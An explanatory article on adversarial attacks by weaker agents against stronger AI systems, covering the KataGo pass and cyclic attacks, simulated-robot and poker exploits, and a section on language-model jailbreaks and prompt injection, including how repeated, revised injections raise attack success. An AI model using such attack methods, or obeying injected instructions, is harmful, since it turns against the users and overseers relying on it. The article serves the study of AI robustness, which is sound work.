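# When weaker attackers find failures in stronger AI systems: evidence from games and language models

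## What does it mean for a weaker agent to break a stronger one?

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate search for situations in which the system fails. Developers run these searches to find faults before release, and people with malicious motives run them afterwards. The attacker may be a person or another AI system, and it can be less capable than the system it attacks.

The clearest demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Computers have beaten the best human professionals at it since 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into blunders. But one of the researchers, a Go novice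 whom KataGo beats, defeated the attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and ended up at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

The attacker planned its moves as if its human opponents would play like KataGo, which favoured the humans. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have changed much, because the attacker also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

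### Policies, best responses and cycles

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. A policy for such a game gives the probability of each available move in every situation a player can face. A Go program at fixed settings is a policy, and so is "always play paper" in rock-paper-scissors. The best response to a policy is whichever policy scores highest against it on average.

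*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013), a tutorial on algorithms for solving games, gives the example of an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Always playing paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game. Always playing rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. No mixture of the three can earn more than the best of them, so always playing paper is a best response to this opponent.

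Always playing paper is a poor strategy in rock-paper-scissors, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every game. It wins more than it loses only against an opponent who plays rock more often than scissors. Beating an opponent whose strategy doesn't change therefore requires knowledge of that opponent, but it may not require much skill at the game.

The same rock-paper-scissors example shows the Go puzzle in a simpler form. "Always paper" beats the 40-30-30 player by 0.1 per game, the 40-30-30 player beats "always scissors" by 0.1, and "always scissors" beats "always paper" every time. Game theorists call this kind of cycle non-transitivity, and where it occurs, no single ranking can predict who beats whom.

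Exploitability measures how beatable a policy is. The value of a game, v\*, is the average score a player can guarantee with perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0, which a player can secure by choosing each gesture with probability one third. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) defines the shortfall of a policy π as v\* − v(π, b(π)), where b(π) is the best response to π and v(π, b(π)) is what π scores against it. Exploitability is this shortfall averaged over the two player positions, though the averaging makes no difference in a symmetric game.

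| Policy | Score against the 40-30-30 player | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.1 | 1 |
| A third each | 0 | 0 |
| 40-30-30 | 0 | 0.1 |

The attacker here is ten times as exploitable as its target and still wins. Nobody can exploit the perfect player, but it gains nothing from the 40-30-30 player's mistake.

Computing exploitability exactly requires searching the whole tree of possible games. That is barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em poker, with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, with about 10^170. Timbers and colleagues instead train an attacker against a player whose policy is fixed. The fixed player is then part of the attacker's environment, which makes the game a single-player problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) can search for a good reply. The result is an adversarial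 policy, a way of playing that makes one particular opponent fail. Its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker may exist.

Ordinary matches can greatly understate how much an agent would lose to the best possible opponent. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker, a card game small enough to calculate this maximum loss exactly. The agent lost 0.72 per game to an opponent produced by an equilibrium-finding algorithm, but about 2.2 per game to an attacker trained specifically against it, close to the true maximum of 2.4.

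Exploitability is a flawed measure of quality because it doesn't distinguish a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play from a program that always resigns. A best-responding opponent wins every game against either. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how hard the exploit is to learn. Wang and colleagues track their attacker's computing time as well as its win rate, because anyone could beat KataGo by training KataGo for longer, and that would reveal no particular weakness. Even if a more efficient method produced a better Go player in a fraction of the time, they would hesitate to call that an attack. They look instead for a cycle, in which the attacker beats the target but loses to players the target beats.

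There was some reason to expect few such cycles among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) compare games such as Go and StarCraft II to a top whose height represents general skill and whose width represents the number of cycles at each skill level. Rankings should be almost reliable near the upper tip. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in real chess data. Cycles are counted using a table with a 1 wherever the row strategy beats the column strategy. The diagonal of the table's third matrix power gives the number of three-step cycles through each strategy. Wang and colleagues present their attacker as a counterexample to the expectation that play at KataGo's level is mostly transitive. The two findings are compatible because a sample of ordinary games contains no player who trained solely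 to beat one opponent, so it can look nearly free of cycles at the top even though a determined attacker can create one.

### Weaker in what respect?

The program that beat KataGo is weaker in the everyday sense that it has less general skill. For language models, general skill is usually measured by a benchmark score. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models and ranked the models by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. It defines the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's, where a score p has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). If the attacker scores 50% and the target scores 80%, their log-odds are 0 and 1.39, so the gap is −1.39. The conversion stretches the top of the scale, where moving from 90% to 95% halves the errors.

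A generally weaker attacker scores below its target on the usual measure of skill. A specialist attacker is trained to beat one target or one class of targets, whatever its general skill. The attacker used against KataGo is both. The attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments are mostly general-purpose models, which the researchers fine-tuned not to refuse the task and then instructed in how to attack.

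Training compute is a separate measure of weakness. The attacker that used the least compute in Wang and colleagues' work trained for 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, but it worked only when KataGo played with little or no look-ahead. The attacker that beat KataGo at superhuman settings needed 2,223 processor-days. Although this was only about 14% of KataGo's training compute, it would take a single V100 about six years.

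An agent can also be weaker because it does less computation per decision. Go programs examine many possible continuations before each move, with each position they examine counting as one visit. The attacker, using 600 visits per move, won 72% of 50 games against KataGo using 10 million, a setting at which a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Giving the attacker more than 600 visits did not help.

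Model size, the number of learned parameters in the network, is easy to look up for open models but is probably the least informative measure of strength. Newer small language models often outscore older large ones, so a small model that breaks a larger one may be the more capable of the two.

### What the attacker can see, and whether the target changes

With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a chat service. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers work this way. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any board position but could not read the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. This helps a lot in a game, because the attacker can query the target's own network to predict how the target will answer each move. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has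 gray-box access to it. White-box access adds the weights and everything else. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "gray-box" more broadly, for any level of knowledge between the two extremes, including cases where the attacker knows the weights and lacks only the training data.

KataGo was also a frozen target, meaning that its weights stayed the same while the attacker practised. A frozen target still responds to each move, but the rule behind its responses does not change, so it will repeat a mistake if the same position comes up again. Most AI models are frozen between updates. An adapting defender is a target that its developers retrain in response to the attacks found against it. They usually use adversarial training, which trains the model on those attacks so that it learns to resist them.

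In rock-paper-scissors, "always paper" earns 0.1 per game for as long as the opponent keeps favouring rock, and nothing once the opponent plays each move a third of the time. Neller and Lanctot describe a procedure called regret matching, in which each player shifts towards the moves that would have done better in past rounds. When both players follow it in a two-player zero-sum game, their average play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone, and exploitability falls to zero. Go programs such as KataGo learn by playing copies of themselves, which is called self-play. Idealised versions of self-play have a similar guarantee, but the practical version does not. KataGo's networks remained open to attack after more than 15,000 processor-days of training, presumably because games against itself seldom reached the positions in which it was weak.

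### Language models as targets

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it on sample answers and human ratings, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that should have no authority over it, such as a sentence hidden in a web page that an AI assistant reads for a user. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of a hidden injection. NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

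An attack on a language model is more lopsided than a game of Go. The attacker needs only one bad reply from the target, whereas a Go player has to defend territory and play well for 200 moves. There is no final score, so a judge must decide which replies count as bad. The judge may be a person, a simple text-matching program or another language model.

A judge's mistakes can look like differences in safety between systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both truly fail on half of all requests and a judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate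 is 60% if the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies, and 46% if those shares are 76% and 16%.

The number of attempts matters even more. Most researchers who compare attackers define attack success rate as the share of test cases in which at least one allowed attempt makes the target fail. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1% and k = 392, this is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from an earlier study, which reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but sampled 392 replies per request for its own method and one for the rival.

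They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, fifty times each and with the randomness of its replies turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. An attacker that only repeats the question is about as weak as an attacker can be. The 83% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because many of the requests proved harmless on inspection, and the study that compiled them had recorded 31% compliance from this model on the first try.

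Other work uses the same name for a different quantity. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed jailbreaks by total attempts, so its rate of 5% to 9% for the most effective family of attacks is not comparable to a rate per request. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) accounts for the number of attempts by reporting the share of scenarios in which the first k all fail, which is much easier to interpret.

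*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks with planted prompt injections. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts and could revise the injection between them, success rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. The agents' ranking also changed. The original injections succeeded less often against Kimi K2 (0.59%) than against Sonnet 5 (2.05%), but Kimi K2 was the most vulnerable of the seven to repeated attempts. The success rate of a single fixed attempt was a poor predictor of what a persistent attacker could do, though the experiment does not separate the effect of revising the attack from that of trying more often.

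Testers also cannot safely extrapolate from a few attempts to many. Some requests succeed almost immediately and others almost never, so the average over a test set does not follow the simple formula for a single request. Earlier work found that jailbreak success follows a power law in the number of attempts, which would let testers use small numbers of attempts to predict success at large ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows this law cleanly. It attributes one reported departure, a switch to exponential growth at large numbers of attempts, to the limited size of the datasets.

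AI systems seem to be getting harder to attack. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) records falling success rates for prompt injection as training methods improved, although Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the rate at about 50% for attackers with ten attempts. Some forecasters expect AI systems that nobody can jailbreak, but Panfilov and colleagues find no empirical evidence for this in the forecast itself. They ask how large the capability gap must become before human-like attacks stop being feasible. Wang and colleagues, who study Go, ask whether improving average performance also improves worst-case performance. Perfect play is out of reach in Go, so every program must have weak spots, but a weaker player can't use one that only a stronger player could find. People who oversee systems more capable than themselves will be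 in the weaker position, so it matters to them whether the attacker's advantage lasts as the targets improve.

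## What did attacks on game-playing agents show before Go?

The attack on KataGo adapted a method that researchers had first tried on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to compete against agents that controlled humanoid bodies in a physics simulator. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the attacker stopped it in 86%. The attacker never stood up; it lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

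### The humanoid contests

The targets came from a public collection of agents that Bansal and colleagues released in 2018. They trained the agents in pairs through self-play, with each agent facing randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Training lasted 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, where a timestep is one round of observing and acting. Each agent observed the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

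Gleave and colleagues froze each target and trained an attacker against it with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The attacker was rewarded for winning and penalized for losing or drawing, with no feedback during the game. It had only black-box access to the target. Its training lasted 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the target's own training, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

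| Game | Task | Result for the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You Shall Not Pass | Stop a runner from crossing a line | Won 86% of games; an ordinary blocker won 47% |
| Kick and Defend | Keep goal in a penalty shootout | Beat the median target more often than ordinary goalkeepers did |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the opponent falls | Won 88%, 62% and 45% against three targets |
| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | Did poorly |

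In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the attacker could not lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead, and one target kept falling over while trying to tackle it. The other two humanoid targets coped better, and the attacker beat them less often than ordinary opponents did.

### Why did the targets fall over?

Gleave and colleagues suspected that the attacker was winning by influencing what the runner saw. To check, they replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting value and had it play the same two blockers again.

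| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against the ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the attacker. So the runner was physically able to reach the line, and seeing the attacker stopped it. More information never makes an ideal reasoner do worse, because it can ignore whatever is useless. The four agents also form a cycle: the normal runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the attacker, which beats the normal runner.

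Not every strange opponent had the same effect. Gleave and colleagues tried opponents that moved at random or did not move at all. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, but as many as 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, which suggests that the kickers were not very good to begin with.

The researchers also examined the targets' activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They recorded a target's activations over 20,000 timesteps of play against an ordinary opponent and fitted a probability distribution to them. Under that distribution, the activations that the attacker caused were the least likely. Those that the random opponent caused were only slightly more likely, yet the random opponent hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Unfamiliar activations alone were therefore not enough to make a target fail, and the attacker had found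 particular ones that led to bad moves.

How much the target observes of its attacker seems to matter too. The attack did much worse in Sumo Ants, where the attacker's joint positions make up 15 of the target's inputs, than in Sumo Humans, where they make up 24. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, which could explain some of the difference.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, came closer to isolating the effect. They used Simple Push, a small game in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the real goal and the other has to work it out. Their attackers failed at first, but succeeded after the researchers added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 symbols. The symbols had no influence on movement or score, and an ideal player would ignore them. The attack did not work with fewer than 25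 symbols.

### Retraining the target

The obvious defence is to train the target against its attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner no longer played well against the ordinary blocker. They then trained another runner against both opponents. It kept most of its skill, losing 57% of games to the ordinary blocker, compared with just under half for the original runner.

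Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on both retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. But they had to win by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had never needed to touch it. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the retraining did appear to protect against attacks that worked purely by confusing the target.

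Meanwhile, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) improved the attack in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that the original method rewards the attacker only for winning, without steering it towards the target's weaknesses. They added a second objective, which favours actions that change the target's next move a lot while changing what the target observes as little as possible. Their attacker had no access to the target's network, so it learned a model that imitates the target from watching it play, and another that predicts the target's next observation. They also used the imitation to estimate how strongly the target's move depended on its opponent at each moment, and gave the second objective more weight when that dependence was strong.

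Averaged over eight training runs, this attacker won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with about 50% for the original method. In a simulated version of the video game Pong, it won 100% of games, compared with 90%. It also learned faster, reaching a 50% win rate in You Shall Not Pass after 11 million steps, compared with 20 million for the original method. The 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported came from the best of five attackers, which is probably why it is so much higher than these averages. A tester whose only attacker fails may just have had a bad training run.

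Wu and colleagues also retrained the target, and again it learned to beat the attacker but stopped beating ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed a stronger attack and found that retraining against it made agents more resistant. But Czempin and Gleave point out that Guo and colleagues did not run a new attack against the retrained agent, a test the retrained runners had failed.

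Czempin and Gleave thought that the target needed more varied opponents. They trained it against a population of n opponents with the same design but different random starting networks, alternating between training the opponents and training the target. All the agents trained for the same number of timesteps, so the procedure takes n + 1 times as much computation as training the target alone.

One of the test games was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Targets that had learned through 25 million timesteps of self-play lost, on average, to attackers with fewer than 15 million timesteps of training. Preparing targets with 80 opponents took 81 times as much training, but it only made attackers take almost twice as long to win, and those that kept training did eventually win.

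The defence needed fewer opponents in Simple Push, where two worked as well as sixteen, presumably because the game offers only a handful of sensible strategies. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends more on the variety of strategies in a game than on its size, but they leave the question open. They also argue that the amount of computation required is often acceptable, since a developer can limit how many games an outsider plays against the target and usually has more computing power than the attacker.

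### Estimating the worst case in poker and Go

Poker researchers calculated lower bounds on exploitability without training an attacker. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has over 10^160 decision points. Their method, local best response, plays ordinary hands against a bot whose strategy it can query. After each of the bot's actions, it queries how likely the bot would have been to take that action with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the bot holds each pair.

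It then chooses the action with the highest expected gain, on the simplifying assumption that nobody bets again afterwards. Suppose the pot holds P chips and the attacker has nothing to call. If the bot folds to a bet of a chips with probability f, and the attacker wins with probability w when the bot calls, the bet is worth

f × P + (1 − f) × (w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × a).

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the attacker bets 100. If the bot folds 60% of the time (f = 0.6) and the attacker wins 30% of the time when called (w = 0.3), the attacker's expected profit is 60 + 0.4 × (60 − 70) = 56 chips. The attacker profits from a bad hand because the bot folds too often.

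Lisý and Bowling tested how much four poker bots could lose to a worst-case opponent. The bots included the second- and third-placed entrants in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the best three bots finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Yet every bot tested could lose more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. Much of the weakness came from a design shortcut that treated similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve. The third-placed bot was less exploitable than the second-placed one, so a higher rank in the competition did not mean a smaller worst-case loss.

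But these bounds can be very loose. Against Slumbot, the runner-up, local best response won 0.76 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start, and 3.76 when the researchers made it wait until the third of the four betting rounds. It lost 0.54 per hand to a bot that did not use the shortcut, with both sides restricted to a few bet sizes. That bot still had a weakness, because a true best response would have won 0.09 per hand.

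Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on knowledge of poker. They replaced the assumption about future betting with a neural network that learns how good each situation is for the attacker, and the one-step calculation with a tree search that explores many possible continuations but focuses on the promising ones. The search compares moves on the attacker's turns and uses the target's own policy to choose moves on the target's turns, so the attacker doesn't prepare for good replies that this target would never make.

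Timbers and colleagues tested the method in Go on copies of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go, chess and shogi. The target ran 800 simulations before each move. The attacker's search predicted the target's moves using only the target's raw network, which takes much less computation but is less accurate. They trained two versions of the target that differed in how they had learned to evaluate positions. Here, too, the better player in ordinary matches was apparently easier to exploit. The weaker version won only 23% of its games against the stronger one, but attackers beat the weaker version in about 20% of games and the stronger version in about 40%.

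The attack improved greatly when Timbers and colleagues trained it in stages, first against a target running one simulation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They report a win rate of around 90% after this training. Wang and colleagues, citing the same training curves, put it at 90% against the target without search and 65% against the target running 800 simulations per move. By either account, changing the order of training was enough to beat a target that had seemed fairly safe. Each experiment needed a lot of computing power, roughly 128 of Google's specialised AI chips.

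### Attackers as training partners

DeepMind had by then made attackers part of the training process. Its AlphaStar program plays StarCraft II, a video game where players build armies and fight in real time, and where strategies beat each other in cycles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar learned in a league of twelve agents. Three of them, the main agents, had to beat everyone. The other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses. Three exploiters played only against the current main agents, and six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to practice partners who expose a friend's flaws rather than trying to beat every opponent.

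All the agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, almost 900 in total over 44 days. The main agents trained partly against these copies, and faced the ones they found harder to beat more often. If a main agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent is selected with a weight of (1 − x)^p, where p controls how strongly the selection favours difficult opponents. With p = 1, an opponent that the main agent beats 30% of the time is selected seven times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. If all opponents were equally likely to be selected, a rare but effective counter-strategy would hardly ever appear, and the main agent could do well without learning to beat it. The exploiters were periodically reset to their starting network, which imitated human players, and searched for weaknesses again.

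The exploiters made the main agents stronger. In a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up, main agents that trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding exploiters of the main agents raised this to 1,693, and adding exploiters of the whole league raised it to 1,824. Under the Elo formula, the 284-point gain corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the main agents that trained without exploiters.

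In the full league, the exploiters that targeted the main agents did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, but exploiters would also do worse if the remaining weaknesses were too hard to find before their next reset. AlphaStar later ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server, but it played there anonymously, so its opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player whom DeepMind quotes, could still spot some of its weaknesses. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before (Garisto, 2019).

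### How good were the targets?

Wang and colleagues describe the simulated robots as subhuman, and add that an attacker in such games can often win by causing small changes in the target's movements. A running humanoid falls over easily. A person could easily get past an opponent lying on the floor, and a better-trained runner might too. The blinding test shows that the runner could reach the line, but not that the opponent would still have confused it after another billion timesteps of training.

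The Go program that Timbers and colleagues attacked was a much better player. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits it was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. But a high win rate against it is not enough to establish a cycle. None of these experiments tested a clearly weak attacker against a clearly superhuman target.

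## How did weak Go programs beat KataGo?

KataGo is a far stronger target than the agents in those experiments. David Wu released it in 2019, and many Go players, including professionals, practise against it and use it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits it would rate more than 600 Elo points above the best human. Their estimate links results between programs, starting from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. This assumes that ratings are transitive at that level, which conflicts with the cycle the paper describes, but a 600-point margin leaves plenty of room for error.

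The researchers trained two attackers. The first gets KataGo to end the game too early. The second captures a large ring of stones that KataGo's network rates as safe.

### The rules behind the attacks

In Go, one player places black stones and the other places white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if good defence can always save it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent can't fill at the same time. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even while it is still on the board.

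Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, players get a point for each of their stones and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets a bonus, here 6.5 points, for moving second.

Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer Go researchers often use Tromp-Taylor rules instead, which score the board automatically. Under these rules, an empty area that touches both colours belongs to nobody, so White can lose the points for a large territory if a single black stone is left inside it. KataGo's version removes some dead stones, but only from territory that its owner would keep even if they passed every turn.

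### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes in the board and produces two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. Even when KataGo plays directly from the policy, it is about as good as a weak professional.

Normally it also searches. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. To decide where to look next, the search starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At a position x where it is KataGo's turn, it picks the move leading to the position c with the highest value of

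V(c) + α × π(c) × √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the network's average estimate over c and every position examined after it, π(c) is the policy's probability for the move to c, and S is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards. The constant α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves worst for KataGo.

Suppose α is 1 and S(x) is 101, so the square root is 10. Move A has an average value of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.5, and the search has examined 49 positions after it, so its score is 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/50 = 0.7. Move B has a lower value of 0.5 and a lower probability of 0.3, but the search has examined only 9 positions after it, so its score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/10 = 0.8. The search therefore examines B next. When the visits run out, KataGo strongly favours the move it has examined most.

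During self-play training, the policy learns to imitate the result of the search and the value learns to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. But the search relies on the network's estimates wherever it stops. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, searching a few moves deeper may only produce more of the same wrong estimates.

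### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker with most of KataGo's own training procedure, but had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The attacker learns only from positions where it is about to move, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.

Like Timbers and colleagues, they also changed the search. On KataGo's turns, the new search samples a move from KataGo's policy to predict its reply, and on the attacker's turns it uses the attacker's own network and a version of the formula above.

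This prediction is almost exact when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo when KataGo searches. The researchers also built a more accurate version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. This multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so an attacker using 600 visits against a KataGo using 4,096 could need about 2.5 million evaluations per move. The researchers mostly used the first version, which needs less computation.

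The attacker's network starts with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would require white-box access and might just have produced a stronger Go player. A random player loses almost every game to KataGo, so it learns very little from wins and losses alone. But KataGo's training procedure also trains the attacker's network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end, and the attacker can learn these even from games it loses.

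A curriculum also helps, as it did for Timbers and colleagues. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the attacker can train against an early network first and move to a later one once it wins more than half its games. After the second attacker reached the strongest network, KataGo's visits were raised in steps, up to 131,072 per move, and the attacker had to win 75% of games at each step.

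Evaluating a position with the attacker's network takes about one forty-eighth of the computation it takes with KataGo's. Most of the training computation went into generating games, with KataGo searching heavily towards the end of training. The second attacker played about a million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's own training, but used 14% as much computation. After about half of that computation, it was already winning 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

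### The pass attack

The first attacker trained only against KataGo playing without search. It then won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest network under the same conditions.

The attacker takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, and scatters some weak stones there. *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the AI safety organisation where several of the researchers work, notes that KataGo could easily capture most of these stones. Instead KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. The attacker scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around the stray stones.

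Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and it predicted an average winning margin of 134.5 points. The attacker's much smaller network predicted its own win rate almost perfectly, so these positions are probably unfamiliar to KataGo rather than inherently hard to judge.

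KataGo without search can also lose to much cruder programs. A program that plays random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the strongest network. An earlier network lost every game to a program that chose random legal moves. These programs usually won because of White's bonus points, and none did well once the strongest network examined four positions per move.

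The trained attacker could beat KataGo with only a little more search. Against KataGo with 8 visits, it won 15% of games, or 88% when its search fully simulated KataGo's. Against 16 visits, it won only 8% even with the full simulation.

### Did KataGo really lose?

The paper's first version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), relied on the pass attack, and many Go players were unimpressed. In a Reddit discussion started by xutw21, several argued that KataGo had won, because two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and counted the territory as KataGo's. Some suspected that the researchers had tested KataGo under rules it had never trained on.

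Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, replied that KataGo had trained on these rules and receives the current rules as an input. The team had also switched off the settings that make it pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the sceptics, thought KataGo had learned that it didn't need to capture stray stones inside its own secure territory, and that the attack exploited this. Gleave explained that the territory in these games did not meet KataGo's strict definition of secure, so the stones would have counted in training too. Pelrine then accepted that the attack was more than a quirk of the rules, and he later joined the team.

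David Wu thought the research was interesting but criticised the first version for calling KataGo "near-superhuman" at 64 visits. He wrote that this might be true in familiar positions, but there was no reason to expect it in positions this strange. According to the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, he could reproduce the weakness in the policy network but found that even a tiny amount of search removed it.

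The critics were largely right on this point. The first version reported that the attack won more than half its games against near-superhuman KataGo, but when the researchers repeated the tests with settings closer to real matches, it stopped working somewhere between 8 and 16 visits. The complaint about the rules was weaker because KataGo had trained on the rules it lost under, although a person could never have won this way under human rules.

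A third criticism in the same LessWrong discussion was that textbooks on multi-agent systems already say self-play can leave a player exploitable. The team answered that most machine learning experts they had asked expected the attack to fail.

To block the pass attack, the researchers added a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The first attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker, so that it won about 46% of games against the original, and introduced a new fault. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so both should pass, but the rule forces KataGo to move. Another attacker, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these positions. It consistently beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

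### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure against the patched KataGo, and the new attacker found a much more serious weakness.

| KataGo's visits per move | Hand-written passing rule | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | On | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| No search | Off | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | On | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| 4,096 | Off | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
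| 1 million | Off | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | Off | 72% of 50 |

The attacker did even better with the passing rule off, so it was not exploiting a side effect of the patch.

The attacker did not find this strategy right away. At around 220 million training steps, it won by getting KataGo to build a large group with few liberties and surrounding that group with distractions, usually stones that KataGo could capture immediately. This worked when KataGo played without search but almost never when it searched with 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps the attacker was mostly building rings, but it needed nearly 500 million steps to beat KataGo consistently when KataGo used search.

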